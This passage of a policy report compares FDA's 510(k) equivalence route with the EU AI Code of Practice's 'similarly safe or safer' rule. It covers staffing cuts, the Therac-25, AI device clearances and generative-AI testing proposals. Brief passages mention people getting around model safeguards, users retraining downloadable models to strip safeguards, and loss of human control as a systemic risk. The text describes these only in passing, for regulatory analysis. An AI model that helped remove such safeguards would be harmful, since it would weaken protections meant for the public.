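Patient groups have not united against this arrangement. In *NHC Comments on MDUFA VI Commitment Letter* (2026), the National Health Council welcomed the draft's attention to FDA's capacity and to timely access. The council includes companies as well as patient organizations, so its comments are imperfect evidence of what patients want. But many patients want new devices soon, and a politician who hears from them may reasonably conclude that the route needs more reviewers, not a new standard. FDA must send Congress the final agreement by 15 January 2027. In November 2026, a senior FDA official did not expect the midterm elections to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

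### Staff cuts and outside reviewers

In February 2025 the Trump administration fired roughly 700 FDA employees who were still on probation, including more than 220 in the device center. About a week later it began rehiring device reviewers. *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices* (Perrone, 2025) reports that AdvaMed had lobbied against the firings and warned that they would slow approvals.

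There was no similar effort to rehire staff at FDA's tobacco center, although industry fees pay for all of its work. Fees alone were therefore not enough to save the device reviewers' jobs. The device industry also wanted the reviewers back, because its products cannot go on sale without their work. It wants FDA's review to be light but competent.

More cuts followed in April, and many experienced people left by choice. The device center had reportedly lost about 22% of its staff by August 2025. If that is right, about 1,760 people remained, and with submissions of all kinds rising from 20,727 to 21,780 in a year, there were about 35% more submissions per employee.

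The center still met most of its review goals, but lawyers told MedTech Dive that its letters to companies had become less detailed and that new reviewers sometimes reversed their predecessors' positions. FDA later began hiring again, and in October 2026 the center's director, Michelle Tarver, said the center was on a "recruiting tear," according to RAPS's *Tarver*. A new reviewer needs two to three years of training. Until then, FDA is in a poor position to propose anything that would require longer reviews. The draft fee agreement commits FDA to hire and keep enough reviewers and other experts, but it replaces the previous agreement's annual hiring targets with reports on staffing and hiring.

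Outside reviewers have done little to reduce FDA's workload. Since 1997 companies have been able to hire an accredited private organization to do the first review of some 510(k)s, such as those for diagnostic ultrasound systems and surgical lasers. FDA then makes the final decision. In September 2026 GAO reported that these organizations had completed 617 reviews in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, about 2% of the total.

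FDA received about $8 million to run the program for fiscal 2023 to 2027. At the pace of the first three years, that is roughly $23,000 a review, on top of what the company pays the outside organization. An ordinary review would cost FDA about $30,000 if the 2005 figure had risen with inflation, so the program saves FDA little.

Outside review would save more if FDA stopped repeating the reviewers' work, and the draft fee agreement makes ending that repetition an objective. FDA's audits of the reviewers would then matter much more, because the company being reviewed chooses and pays its reviewer. GAO found that FDA had set no time frames for completing the audits or reporting their results.

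### Lawsuits as a second check

The 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury that finds a design defective in effect imposes a requirement, so companies argued that the law protected them from many injury suits. Whether the Supreme Court agreed depended on the route the device had taken to market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the design of her cleared pacemaker lead, which had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. FDA had found the lead equivalent to older ones but had not required any particular design, so a jury's verdict could not conflict with a federal requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter that FDA had approved through PMA burst in a patient's artery. FDA had reviewed the catheter's design, and the company could not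 make a change affecting safety without permission. The Court held that federal law blocked the claims, though patients may still sue if a company has broken FDA's rules.

Clearance thus leaves a company exposed to lawsuits, which makes light review easier to defend. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion over the ASR hip, and the risk of a payment that large gives any large manufacturer a strong reason to test more than FDA asks. Rogers found that serious injuries fell after companies lost a legal defense based on their compliance with FDA's rules, which offers some support for this argument. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep the jury in a vaginal mesh case from hearing about the product's clearance, so a manufacturer cannot count on its clearance to persuade a jury either.

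But lawsuits come after the injury. They also work badly against a small company that cannot pay, and in Rogers's data safety improved mostly among large companies. If an implant takes ten years to fail, the managers who launched it may have left by then.

The two rulings should also have made approval more attractive to companies. Leaving aside the profits lost to delay, a company that saw more than a 2% chance of a settlement as large as the ASR's would find protection from it worth the extra $51 million. But a company cannot normally get this protection for a single Class II device. It would have to persuade FDA to move the whole device type to Class III, and every competitor would then need approval too.

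Liability cannot have been the original reason for keeping the route, because Congress wrote equivalence into law six years before *Lohr*. But it may have made it easier to leave the route alone later. Bills to reverse *Riegel* failed in 2008 and 2009, so patients could still sue over cleared devices but had little right to sue over approved ones.

### A trap, a bargain or a stricter review

The political scientist Paul Pierson argues that a policy can become harder to replace as people invest in it, which he calls path dependence. Each cleared device adds to the stock of predicates, and companies, reviewers and lawyers have built their working methods around them. Replacing the 510(k) route would have been much easier in 1980 than it is now.

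However, the Institute of Medicine proposed replacing the route, and FDA rejected the proposal the day it appeared. Most companies also wanted to keep the route, which suggests that they and FDA were not stuck with it against their will. FDA has also moved individual device types from clearance to approval, including prolapse mesh and metal-on-metal hips. These changes were slow and came after many injuries, but they show that devices can be moved out of the route one type at a time.

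The implants fit better with Jacob Hacker's idea of policy drift, in which a rule's text stays the same but its effects change because the world does. (Predicate drift, by contrast, is a change in the products.) In 1976 the House committee imagined equivalence being used mainly for copies and minor variations, but by 2005 companies were using it for mesh kits and large metal hips. A group that benefits from this kind of drift only has to prevent an update, not win a vote for a weaker rule, and the device industry did prevent one in 2012.

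Defenders would say that the route has lasted because it is a sound trade-off for moderate-risk products. The evidence supports them for most devices. Serious recalls of cleared devices are rare, and Rogers found that moving suitable device types from approval to clearance increased innovation with no clear loss of safety. The argument is weaker for permanent implants. It also does not explain why neither the industry nor Congress would pay a few million dollars for better monitoring.

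Shapiro argues instead that the 1976 route has not really survived, because FDA turned a notice into a real review and kept the name. FDA's costs partly support this. In 1987 a 510(k) took about 20 hours to review. If it had still taken 20 hours in 2005, when a review cost FDA $18,200, each hour would have cost $910, so reviewers must have been doing far more work by then.

But premarket approval (PMA) had become more demanding too. A PMA took 60 times as many hours as a 510(k) in 1987 and cost 48 times as much in 2005, so the gap had narrowed only a little. FDA also cleared most of the prolapse mesh after the stricter 1990 law, without asking whether it worked better than stitches.

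The most likely explanation is that clearance is a reasonable trade-off for the ordinary Class II device, while for some implants it is a poor arrangement that no party has enough reason to change. Reviews have become stricter for both, but for implants the comparison with an earlier device still leaves out what patients most need to know. Nobody has measured the avoidable harm, so it is uncertain how many implants this applies to.

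Better evidence could settle some of this. FDA could remove the names and dates from the ProteGen and ASR XL filings, mix them with current filings, and give the set to reviewers who do not recognize the old ones. If the reviewers asked for clinical trials of those two devices, Shapiro would be right that the review has changed in substance. To test the bargain, researchers would need to link individual implants to patients' records and compare injuries from cleared and approved devices of similar risk.

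Path dependence is harder to test, because it depends on what people would do if leaving the route were easy. Congress could test it by offering to pay for the extra reviews of a few types of implant and allowing a long transition for products already on sale. If companies still objected, the difficulty of switching was not what had kept them on the route.

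## AI software cleared as a medical device

FDA reviewed devices that relied on software well before machine learning became common. An early one, a radiation machine called the Therac-25, injured patients after its maker reused software from older machines but left out hardware that had kept the software's errors harmless.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces it to two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both added a computer to older designs that worked without one, and both kept the hardware interlocks, which stop the beam if something is out of place. For the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) reused software from both machines but dropped some of the interlocks and relied on the software instead.

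FDA required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner do not name the predicate, but the Therac-20 would have been an obvious choice because it gave the same two treatments.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment, all within about eight seconds. The machine took that long to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam kept the far stronger setting for X-rays. The patient was due to receive 180 rads and may have received 16,500 to 25,000. By then, the clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years without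 a serious accident.

The Therac-20 had the same fault that caused the Tyler accidents. Students learning to use one at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses, and a physicist traced this to the fault. No one was hurt, because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The Therac-20's good record was therefore poor evidence that the Therac-25 would be safe. The Therac-20's software had seemed safe because the hardware was catching its errors. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that reusing software does not guarantee that a new system will be safe.

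FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. After another overdose in January 1987, the agency asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL's final repair plan added hardware safeguards, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse.

A reviewer today would have stronger grounds to object. FDA issued K86-3, its guidance on judging equivalence, two months after the second Tyler accident. Under the current test, replacing interlocks with software would be a significant change in technology, and FDA could ask what happens to the patient when the software fails.

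### What is on FDA's list

FDA publishes a list of authorized devices that use AI. It had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the list up to the end of 2025, which found that FDA had cleared 1,376 of 1,430 devices (96%) through 510(k).

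That share is close to the 98% usually given for devices of all kinds, so AI companies use the route about as much as other device makers do. Critics nevertheless often cite the share as a sign of special leniency toward AI.

Most of the products help doctors with medical images. RAPS (2025) reported that of the 903 devices on the list in August 2024, 77% were for radiology and 74% were software with no hardware of their own.

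### How learned software passes the equivalence test

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts a model's numerical settings until the model gives good answers on a large set of examples, such as scans on which radiologists have marked the tumors. Under the equivalence test, this is a difference in technology, not in intended use, so it need not prevent clearance.

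The clearance of AI software can look ordinary, as it did for syngo.CT Extended Functionality, a program that removes bone from CT images so that doctors can see what lies behind it. The predicate, an earlier version, found the bone by traditional image processing. The new version used deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered networks, according to *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The main question for both versions was whether they found the bone correctly, and a company can test that without knowing how either works.

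Other programs have moved much further from their predicates. Shrestha (2026), in *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, screened 1,457 FDA records of AI devices and found 85 devices whose predicate was for a different part of the body. One line of products runs as follows:

| Product | What it looks for | Route and predicate |
|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | Possible strokes, on CT scans with contrast dye | De Novo, no predicate |
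| Aidoc's head program | Urgent findings on head CT scans without dye | 510(k), citing ContaCT |
| Aidoc's later programs | Neck fractures, free gas in the abdomen, rib fractures | Separate 510(k)s, citing the head program |

This chain started better than the one behind the ASR XL hip, because FDA weighed ContaCT's own risks and benefits. But the benefit of an alert depends on the condition, because a few minutes can matter a great deal to a stroke patient and much less to someone with a broken rib. Shrestha reports that FDA repeatedly asked for proof of accuracy on the new body part but did not ask whether patients did better.

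Some pairings of device and predicate are odder. One company cited software that outlines the chambers of the heart as the predicate for software that measures ovarian follicles. Another cited a desktop urine analyzer as the predicate for an app that reads test strips with a phone camera. But when a company made a kind of claim for its software that had never been cleared for any device, the software generally went through De Novo instead.

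Shrestha's firm, Innolitics, is paid to prepare such filings, and the article recommends predicate drift to companies as a deliberate strategy. If a device is too different from any predicate, a company can get there in two successive clearances. Clarius extended its software from the bladder to the prostate and then to a nerve in the arm, and "each hop read as a modest delta."

### Updates and the test that goes with them

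A company can retrain its software and send the new version to every hospital, whereas a hip implant stays the same after surgery. Few companies seem to have retrained their software. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI devices with filings up to July 2023. Companies had reported updates to 101 of them, but retraining on new data for only six. Most of the other updates added functions or widened the claims. A significant change normally needs a new 510(k), and new data are expensive, so adding a feature that customers will notice pays better than retraining.

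Leaving a model unchanged has risks too, because patients and scanners differ between hospitals. Wu's team trained models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, using images from three American hospitals. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.835 on NIH patients but 0.645 on patients in Boston. After retraining on 5,000 Boston images, its score rose to 0.883 in Boston but fell to 0.691 on NIH patients.

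A company that tested the retrained model only in Boston would have reported a large improvement, but NIH patients would have received a worse product. A comparison of old and new versions therefore has to cover the places where doctors already use the old one.

### Kim's case against equivalence

Robert Kim, a legal scholar who also works in computer science, thinks the comparison is a mistake. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that people can learn a good deal about a physical device from its design. A doctor can use a catheter's width and flow rate to work out where it will be safe. But it is hard to tell much about what a machine-learning model does from its design, because the same kind of network can recognize speech or sort particle collisions.

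Even two models with the same design and the same training data can behave differently, because training starts from random settings. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four identical networks and found that one network had learned some things the others had not. If so, having the "same technological characteristics" is no evidence that two AI devices are equally safe.

Kim also objects to comparing AI with software that did not learn. WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that FDA cleared in 2020, has a predicate chain that goes back at least to 1991 and includes devices that do not use AI. Kim says FDA gives no clear standard for deciding when such a difference raises new questions. He would require clinical testing, and he considers regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new center for it within FDA.

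Kim is right that similar design proves little, but a company can show equivalence in another way. It can run the new program and the old one on the same stored scans, with the right answers already established, and count the errors. Software is easier to compare this way than hip implants are, because a company can run a program on 10,000 old X-rays in an afternoon, while nobody could have found the ASR XL's revision rate that quickly.

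When a new device's technology differs from that of its predicate, the law requires data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Kim therefore goes too far when he writes that the 510(k) route has "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise." *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at FDA, explains that performance data must support the specific use a company claims.

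FDA's handling of actual filings indicates that it expects performance tests. The agency looked back over several years of clearances for one type of software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, it had put every filing on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

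His complaint is much stronger if "testing" means clinical trials. He cites a 2024 survey by Joshi and colleagues in which companies had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of AI devices. He also cites Yu, Mohajer and Eng's review of 86 programs for reading scans. Of these, 70 did worse on images from outside the data used to develop them. About half of the 86 lost five percentage points or less, but a few lost more than 20.

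Delfino and colleagues also describe a gap in the evidence companies submit, which supports Kim's argument. Many imaging products have very general indications, such as producing images of the whole body. Companies usually back these with laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality, and generally give FDA no data on particular clinical tasks.

In a study by Jensen and colleagues, three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using standard CT images and images made with less radiation and then enhanced by AI. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found 136 of 161 tumors on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. The lower radiation dose may explain some of the loss. Even so, a review that relied on image quality would have favored the AI images, although the readers missed more tumors on them.

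Tests on stored scans also don't show how doctors use the results. Kim gives the example of software that alerts a specialist to a possible stroke but is not meant to diagnose it. If its alerts usually turn out to be right, doctors may start to assume that a patient without an alert has not had a stroke. Bile-duct stents and vaginal mesh had already shown how far a device's actual use can differ from the use FDA reviewed.

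The equivalence test can work for AI software with a narrow claim, if the company tests the software on patients like those it will serve. The test works badly for products with broad claims. Recall rates don't settle how well it works for AI software, because the rate that Dubin and colleagues found for radiology devices includes scanners and other hardware.

### Agreeing to changes in advance

If every retraining needs a new 510(k), companies will rarely retrain their software. FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which it agrees in advance to certain changes. For example, a company that sells software for flagging collapsed lungs on X-rays might use such a plan if it expects to improve the software as more images come in.

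1. In its 510(k), the company names the changes it wants to make later. It might list retraining on images from more hospitals. It could not use the plan to start flagging brain tumors, which would be a new use.
2. It describes the method: where the images will come from, who will decide the right answer for each, and how it will retrain the model.
3. It sets tests and limits. The new version might have to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs at every test hospital, with no more false alarms than the version on sale. (These limits are invented.)
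4. It explains what could go wrong with each change and how the tests would reveal it.
5. FDA reviews the plan together with the device and can ask for stricter tests before clearing both.
6. When the company retrains the model, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another 510(k). If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan does not cover needs a new filing.

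A good plan deals with drift better than a predicate chain because, with a fixed floor of 90%, the tenth version has to pass the same test as the first. This protection depends on the choice of hospitals, as the Boston experiment shows. It also weakens if the company keeps using the same test images, because after many attempts it may end up with a model that performs better on those images than on new patients.

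The company runs the tests itself, so FDA also has to trust it to follow the plan. The plan is still an improvement on the ordinary rule for modifications, under which the company largely decides whether FDA reviews a change.

### Why one clearance does not vouch for the next product

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned FDA to exempt four types of AI program from 510(k) under certain conditions. The programs help radiologists diagnose suspected cancers, analyze images, decide which scans to read first, or detect and diagnose disease in one step. Manufacturers would have judged the risks themselves and planned how to monitor their products after sale. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition.

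FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports that the agency said a company with one clearance may lack skill in, or even experience with, the methods used to develop the cleared device. A clearance shows that one product matched one predicate, but not that the company will use suitable methods for its next product or that methods suited to one disease will suit another. As evidence, FDA cited filings it had put on hold, many of them from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

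This is consistent with the use of predicates. A developer may cite an old program as the predicate for a new one, but still has to produce test results for the new one. Harrison.ai's proposal would have removed FDA's check on those results.

The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if a program went wrong, because they see the same images. FDA replied that they often can't tell from the images. A doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the program was right to flag a spot on a screening mammogram. The agency suggested change control plans as a better way to achieve some of the petition's goals.

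FDA evidently saw more risk in these programs than in the simple devices that it exempted two months later.

### Testing a device the way one tests a clinician

The equivalence test depends on a clear intended use, so it is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, warned that uncertainty about what such a device might produce can make it difficult to confirm the limits of its use. The underlying model may also belong to another company, which can change it at any time.

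Few devices that use generative AI have reached FDA. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics says that in December 2025 FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The two accounts may differ over what counts as regulated use, because in UpDoc's product the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the medical steps.

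On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper with a different approach, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. FDA would first place each function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, recommending a cream for poison ivy would rank low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room would rank high, even though the device only gives information.

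The company would then test the finished device, not just the model inside it, on up to ten kinds of ability. These include recognizing an emergency, staying within its role when a user tries to push it further, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Sending every patient to the emergency room would also count as a failure.

Evidence from more realistic settings would come next, ranging from old patient records to a full clinical study. The options in between are trials in which doctors do not see the device's answers and conversations with actors playing patients. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, but not every device would need a full study. When a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

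The predicate would matter much less under this approach, because the main comparison would be with good medical practice. If FDA used the same tests for every company, it could also compare products directly and hold later ones to the same standard. But if the tests are public, the questions may have been in a model's training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well it performs.

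None of this is policy yet. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, FDA says it is not proposing policy changes and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It might need them, because a company with a suitable predicate could argue that the law requires equivalence to that device, not a passing grade on an exam. FDA also suggested a confidential file in which a model's developer could describe the model for companies that build on it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each company would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

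FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this trade, which would lower its clients' costs before they have any revenue. The argument for it is good, because no test before sale can cover every conversation a patient might have, and companies can check software in use far more easily than they can check an implant.

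But FDA has had trouble getting the monitoring in such bargains, as its fee negotiations with the industry showed. If it makes the trade, it should require the monitoring as a condition of sale and settle beforehand who will pay for it and what results would require taking a product off the market.

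## The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" AI models

FDA reviews a medical AI product by comparing it with a predicate for a particular use. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no particular use, but a company can still qualify for lighter duties under a European code of practice by comparing a new model with an earlier one.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its maker must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

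The Act leaves the details open, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University (2025).

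A company that follows the safety chapter assesses each systemic risk separately. It always assesses four: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. Before release, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. It describes all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Normally it must also have outside evaluators test the model.

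That is a lot of work for a model well behind the frontier. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models is one way to focus the effort on the most capable models.

### The safe reference model

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how to compare a new model with an earlier one, called a safe reference model, which serves as the predicate. The appendix compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model can match the reference on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

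A model can become a reference in two ways. Either it was on the market before 10 July 2025, when the Code appeared, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the company has found the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received the Model Report.

The date rule grandfathers older models, much as section 510(k) does preamendments devices. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, meet the rule whether or not anyone assessed them as the Code requires. But an old reference model does less harm than an old predicate device can. The metal hips of the 1960s set a low standard for later ones, whereas a new AI model must be no more capable than its reference. Older models are mostly less capable, so a company that cites one faces a harder test.

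The company must also know the reference model well, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, a company is assumed to have this knowledge of its own models, but of another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numerical values learned in training). In practice this rules out a competitor's closed model. A device company, by contrast, can cite a rival's product without knowing much about how the rival tested it.

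Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Under section 510(k), the ASR XL hip implant remained a valid predicate after its recall. An AI model with a comparable record would probably fail this condition.

### What the new model has to show

The company first looks for any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. If it finds one, the new model does not qualify as similarly safe or safer.

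The company then runs quick standard tests, or benchmarks, of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.

Even with suitable scores, a model qualifies only if the company knows of no difference from the reference model in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think the risk is greater. The company must also allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

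Each comparison is between specific versions of models, so a company that gives an old model new tools or retrains it for a new purpose can't assume that the earlier comparison still holds.

### What qualifying saves

Mainly, the company does not need to have outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release. After release, it does not have to give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report that the Code requires for its most capable models.

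The company must still do its own risk assessment, write the Model Report, justify the comparison it makes there and report serious incidents. So the rule mainly spares the company outside scrutiny, whereas the 510(k) route often spares a device company a clinical trial.

The Code also has a comparison rule for protecting models against theft. A company need not follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little. But the downloadable model does not have to be safe, so as downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover increasingly capable models, whatever risks they pose.

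### A smaller model and a more capable successor

Suppose a company has fully assessed a model called Large. The company now plans to release Small, a cheaper model trained on Large's answers, and later a successor to Large. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Large (reference) | Small | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 78 | 71 | 86 |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 60 | 52 | 69 |
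| Cyberattacks | 63 | 65 | 74 |

Small easily passes the score test for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to judge, because Small scored two points higher. If the test has 200 questions, the difference between two such scores is uncertain by nearly 10 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce that gap. But Small could also be about 11 points better. Under the Code, companies are supposed to allow for such errors, so a noisy test should count against the company. With 2,000 questions, the uncertainty would fall to about 3 points, and the company could argue that any increase was minor. Alternatively, it could hire outside evaluators for cyberattacks alone.

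The company also has to look at Small's safeguards. Suppose Large refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests but Small refuses only 90. Ten times as many would get through, and the company would have to fix this before it could call Small similarly safe. Suppose also that Large had run only on the company's servers, but the company wanted to let people download Small. It would then face a new risk scenario, because users could retrain Small to remove its safeguards.

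The successor fails because it scores 8 to 11 points higher on every test, which is hard to call minor. Better safeguards would not help, since the score test measures ability. This is reasonable, because people regularly find ways around safeguards, and the ability is still there when they do. That also answers the objection that a rule for "safer" models ought to reward a more capable model with excellent safeguards, which might be safer overall than a weaker model with poor ones. The score test sends each large advance in capability to outside evaluators.

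The 510(k) test sets no such limit, so large metal hips and mesh kits could pass it. If most new AI models are small, the European rule could become the route most models take without becoming the route for the riskiest ones.

### How the rule compares with 510(k)

| | 510(k) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, before sale | The company, which gives its reasons to the AI Office |
| Whose earlier product | Any company's | Usually the company's own |
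| Record of the earlier product | Legally marketed, but perhaps never assessed on its own merits | On sale before the Code or fully assessed, with no grounds to think its risk unacceptable |
| Margin allowed | No general figure in the law | Negligible error, or a minor increase in ability that does not materially raise the risk |
| If the earlier product proves unsafe | Later products normally keep their clearances | The company has six months to find another reference or take on the full duties |
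| Public record | FDA publishes its clearances | No summary required if the model qualifies |

The Code is stricter about the earlier product but much looser about who judges the comparison. On the second point it resembles section 510(k) as Congress first passed it. But section 510(k) required notice 90 days before sale, while an AI company can send its Model Report on the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The company's interim report does not have to justify treating the model as similarly safe, so the AI Office might first see the comparison three weeks after release.

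The company that makes the comparison also benefits from a favorable result, so it matters whether anyone checks it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

The AI Office is at least free to disagree. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity." A company could therefore follow Appendix 2 as it understood it and still have to defend the result. CSET had written in 2025 that regulators would presume a company complied with the Act if it followed the Code.

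Outsiders will find the comparisons hard to check. Researchers could trace the earlier devices behind the ASR XL's clearance because FDA's records were public, but the Code requires little publication, which CSET criticized. It lets companies publish least about the models that qualify under Appendix 2.

### When a reference loses its status

The six-month rule addresses a fault that 510(k) still has. Under a similar rule for devices, the makers of products that had cited the ProteGen sling as a predicate would have had six months after its recall to cite another or submit to a full review.

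That might not have changed much. Ethicon could perhaps have named ProteGen's own predicate, Mersilene. An AI company with several assessed models could likewise switch references, but it would have to repeat the comparison, and the new reference would need to be at least as capable as the model in question.

Six months is also a long time for a model that millions of people may be using. Another part of the Code, which can apply sooner, makes a serious incident involving a "similar model" (a term that includes a model's safe reference) a reason to update the Model Report within a reasonable time. If the incident materially undermines the case for the newer model's safety, the company must repeat the risk assessment.

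Appendix 2 has no procedure for the AI Office to withdraw a model's status as a reference. The company is expected to notice when the conditions no longer hold, although it would lose the lighter duties by admitting this.

### Whether a chain can form

Suppose outside evaluators have tested model A, and the company releases model B as similarly safe without such tests. The Code can be read as either allowing or forbidding the company to then cite B for model C, depending on what it means to complete the "full" risk assessment.

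The better reading is that B can't be a reference. When a reference loses its status, Appendix 2 requires the company to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a model like B has skipped part of it. This stricter reading also fits the Code's instruction to interpret its terms according to their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The argument for the looser reading is that B's maker did have to carry out the assessment before release, and the exemption from outside evaluation is written into the instructions for it, so B arguably completed everything the Code required.

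On the looser reading, small increases in ability could add up, as small losses in performance can in a predicate chain. Ten increases of 2% make about 22%. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested. Most companies could do this easily, since the reference model is usually their own and they can run both models on the same tests.

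Even under the stricter reading, two kinds of model can serve as a reference without any outside evaluation: models from before July 2025, and newer models whose makers looked for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In both cases, the safety case for the later model relies on a judgment that no outside evaluator has tested.

The standard can also shift without a chain. Each time a company fully assesses a more capable model, that model can serve as a reference, and later models can be as capable as it is. This is less worrying than predicate drift, because someone has examined each increase. But as CSET points out, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. If a company accepts too much risk when it assesses its best model, the error carries over to every smaller model for which it is the reference.

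### AI products already on sale

The AI Act also has grandfathering rules, separate from the Code. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

| Product | On the market before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output as AI-made | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
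| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 |

The EU set a date by which older general-purpose models must comply with the AI Act, which the drafters of the 1976 device law declined to do for older devices. Until that date, a company can use a model from before July 2025 as a safe reference even though that model does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements.

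Most high-risk systems have no such date. An old hiring program can stay on sale indefinitely if its maker does not change the design. According to the 2026 regulation, one unit sold before the cutoff exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could sell a single copy in November 2027 and keep selling the program for years, much as Procter & Gamble did with its surgical drapes in 1976.

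The European exemption is narrower in that a competitor can't claim it by showing that its own program is equivalent. This stops the exemption from spreading, but it gives the maker of the old program an advantage over newer rivals. It also discourages that maker from improving the program, since a significant change would make all the requirements apply at once.

The 2026 amendments moved the cutoff for high-risk systems, originally 2 August 2026, back by 16 or 24 months, so products that first go on sale in that period will also be exempt. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). FDA had the same trouble with performance standards for Class II devices. For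 general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by then, which leaves the Code as the main guide.

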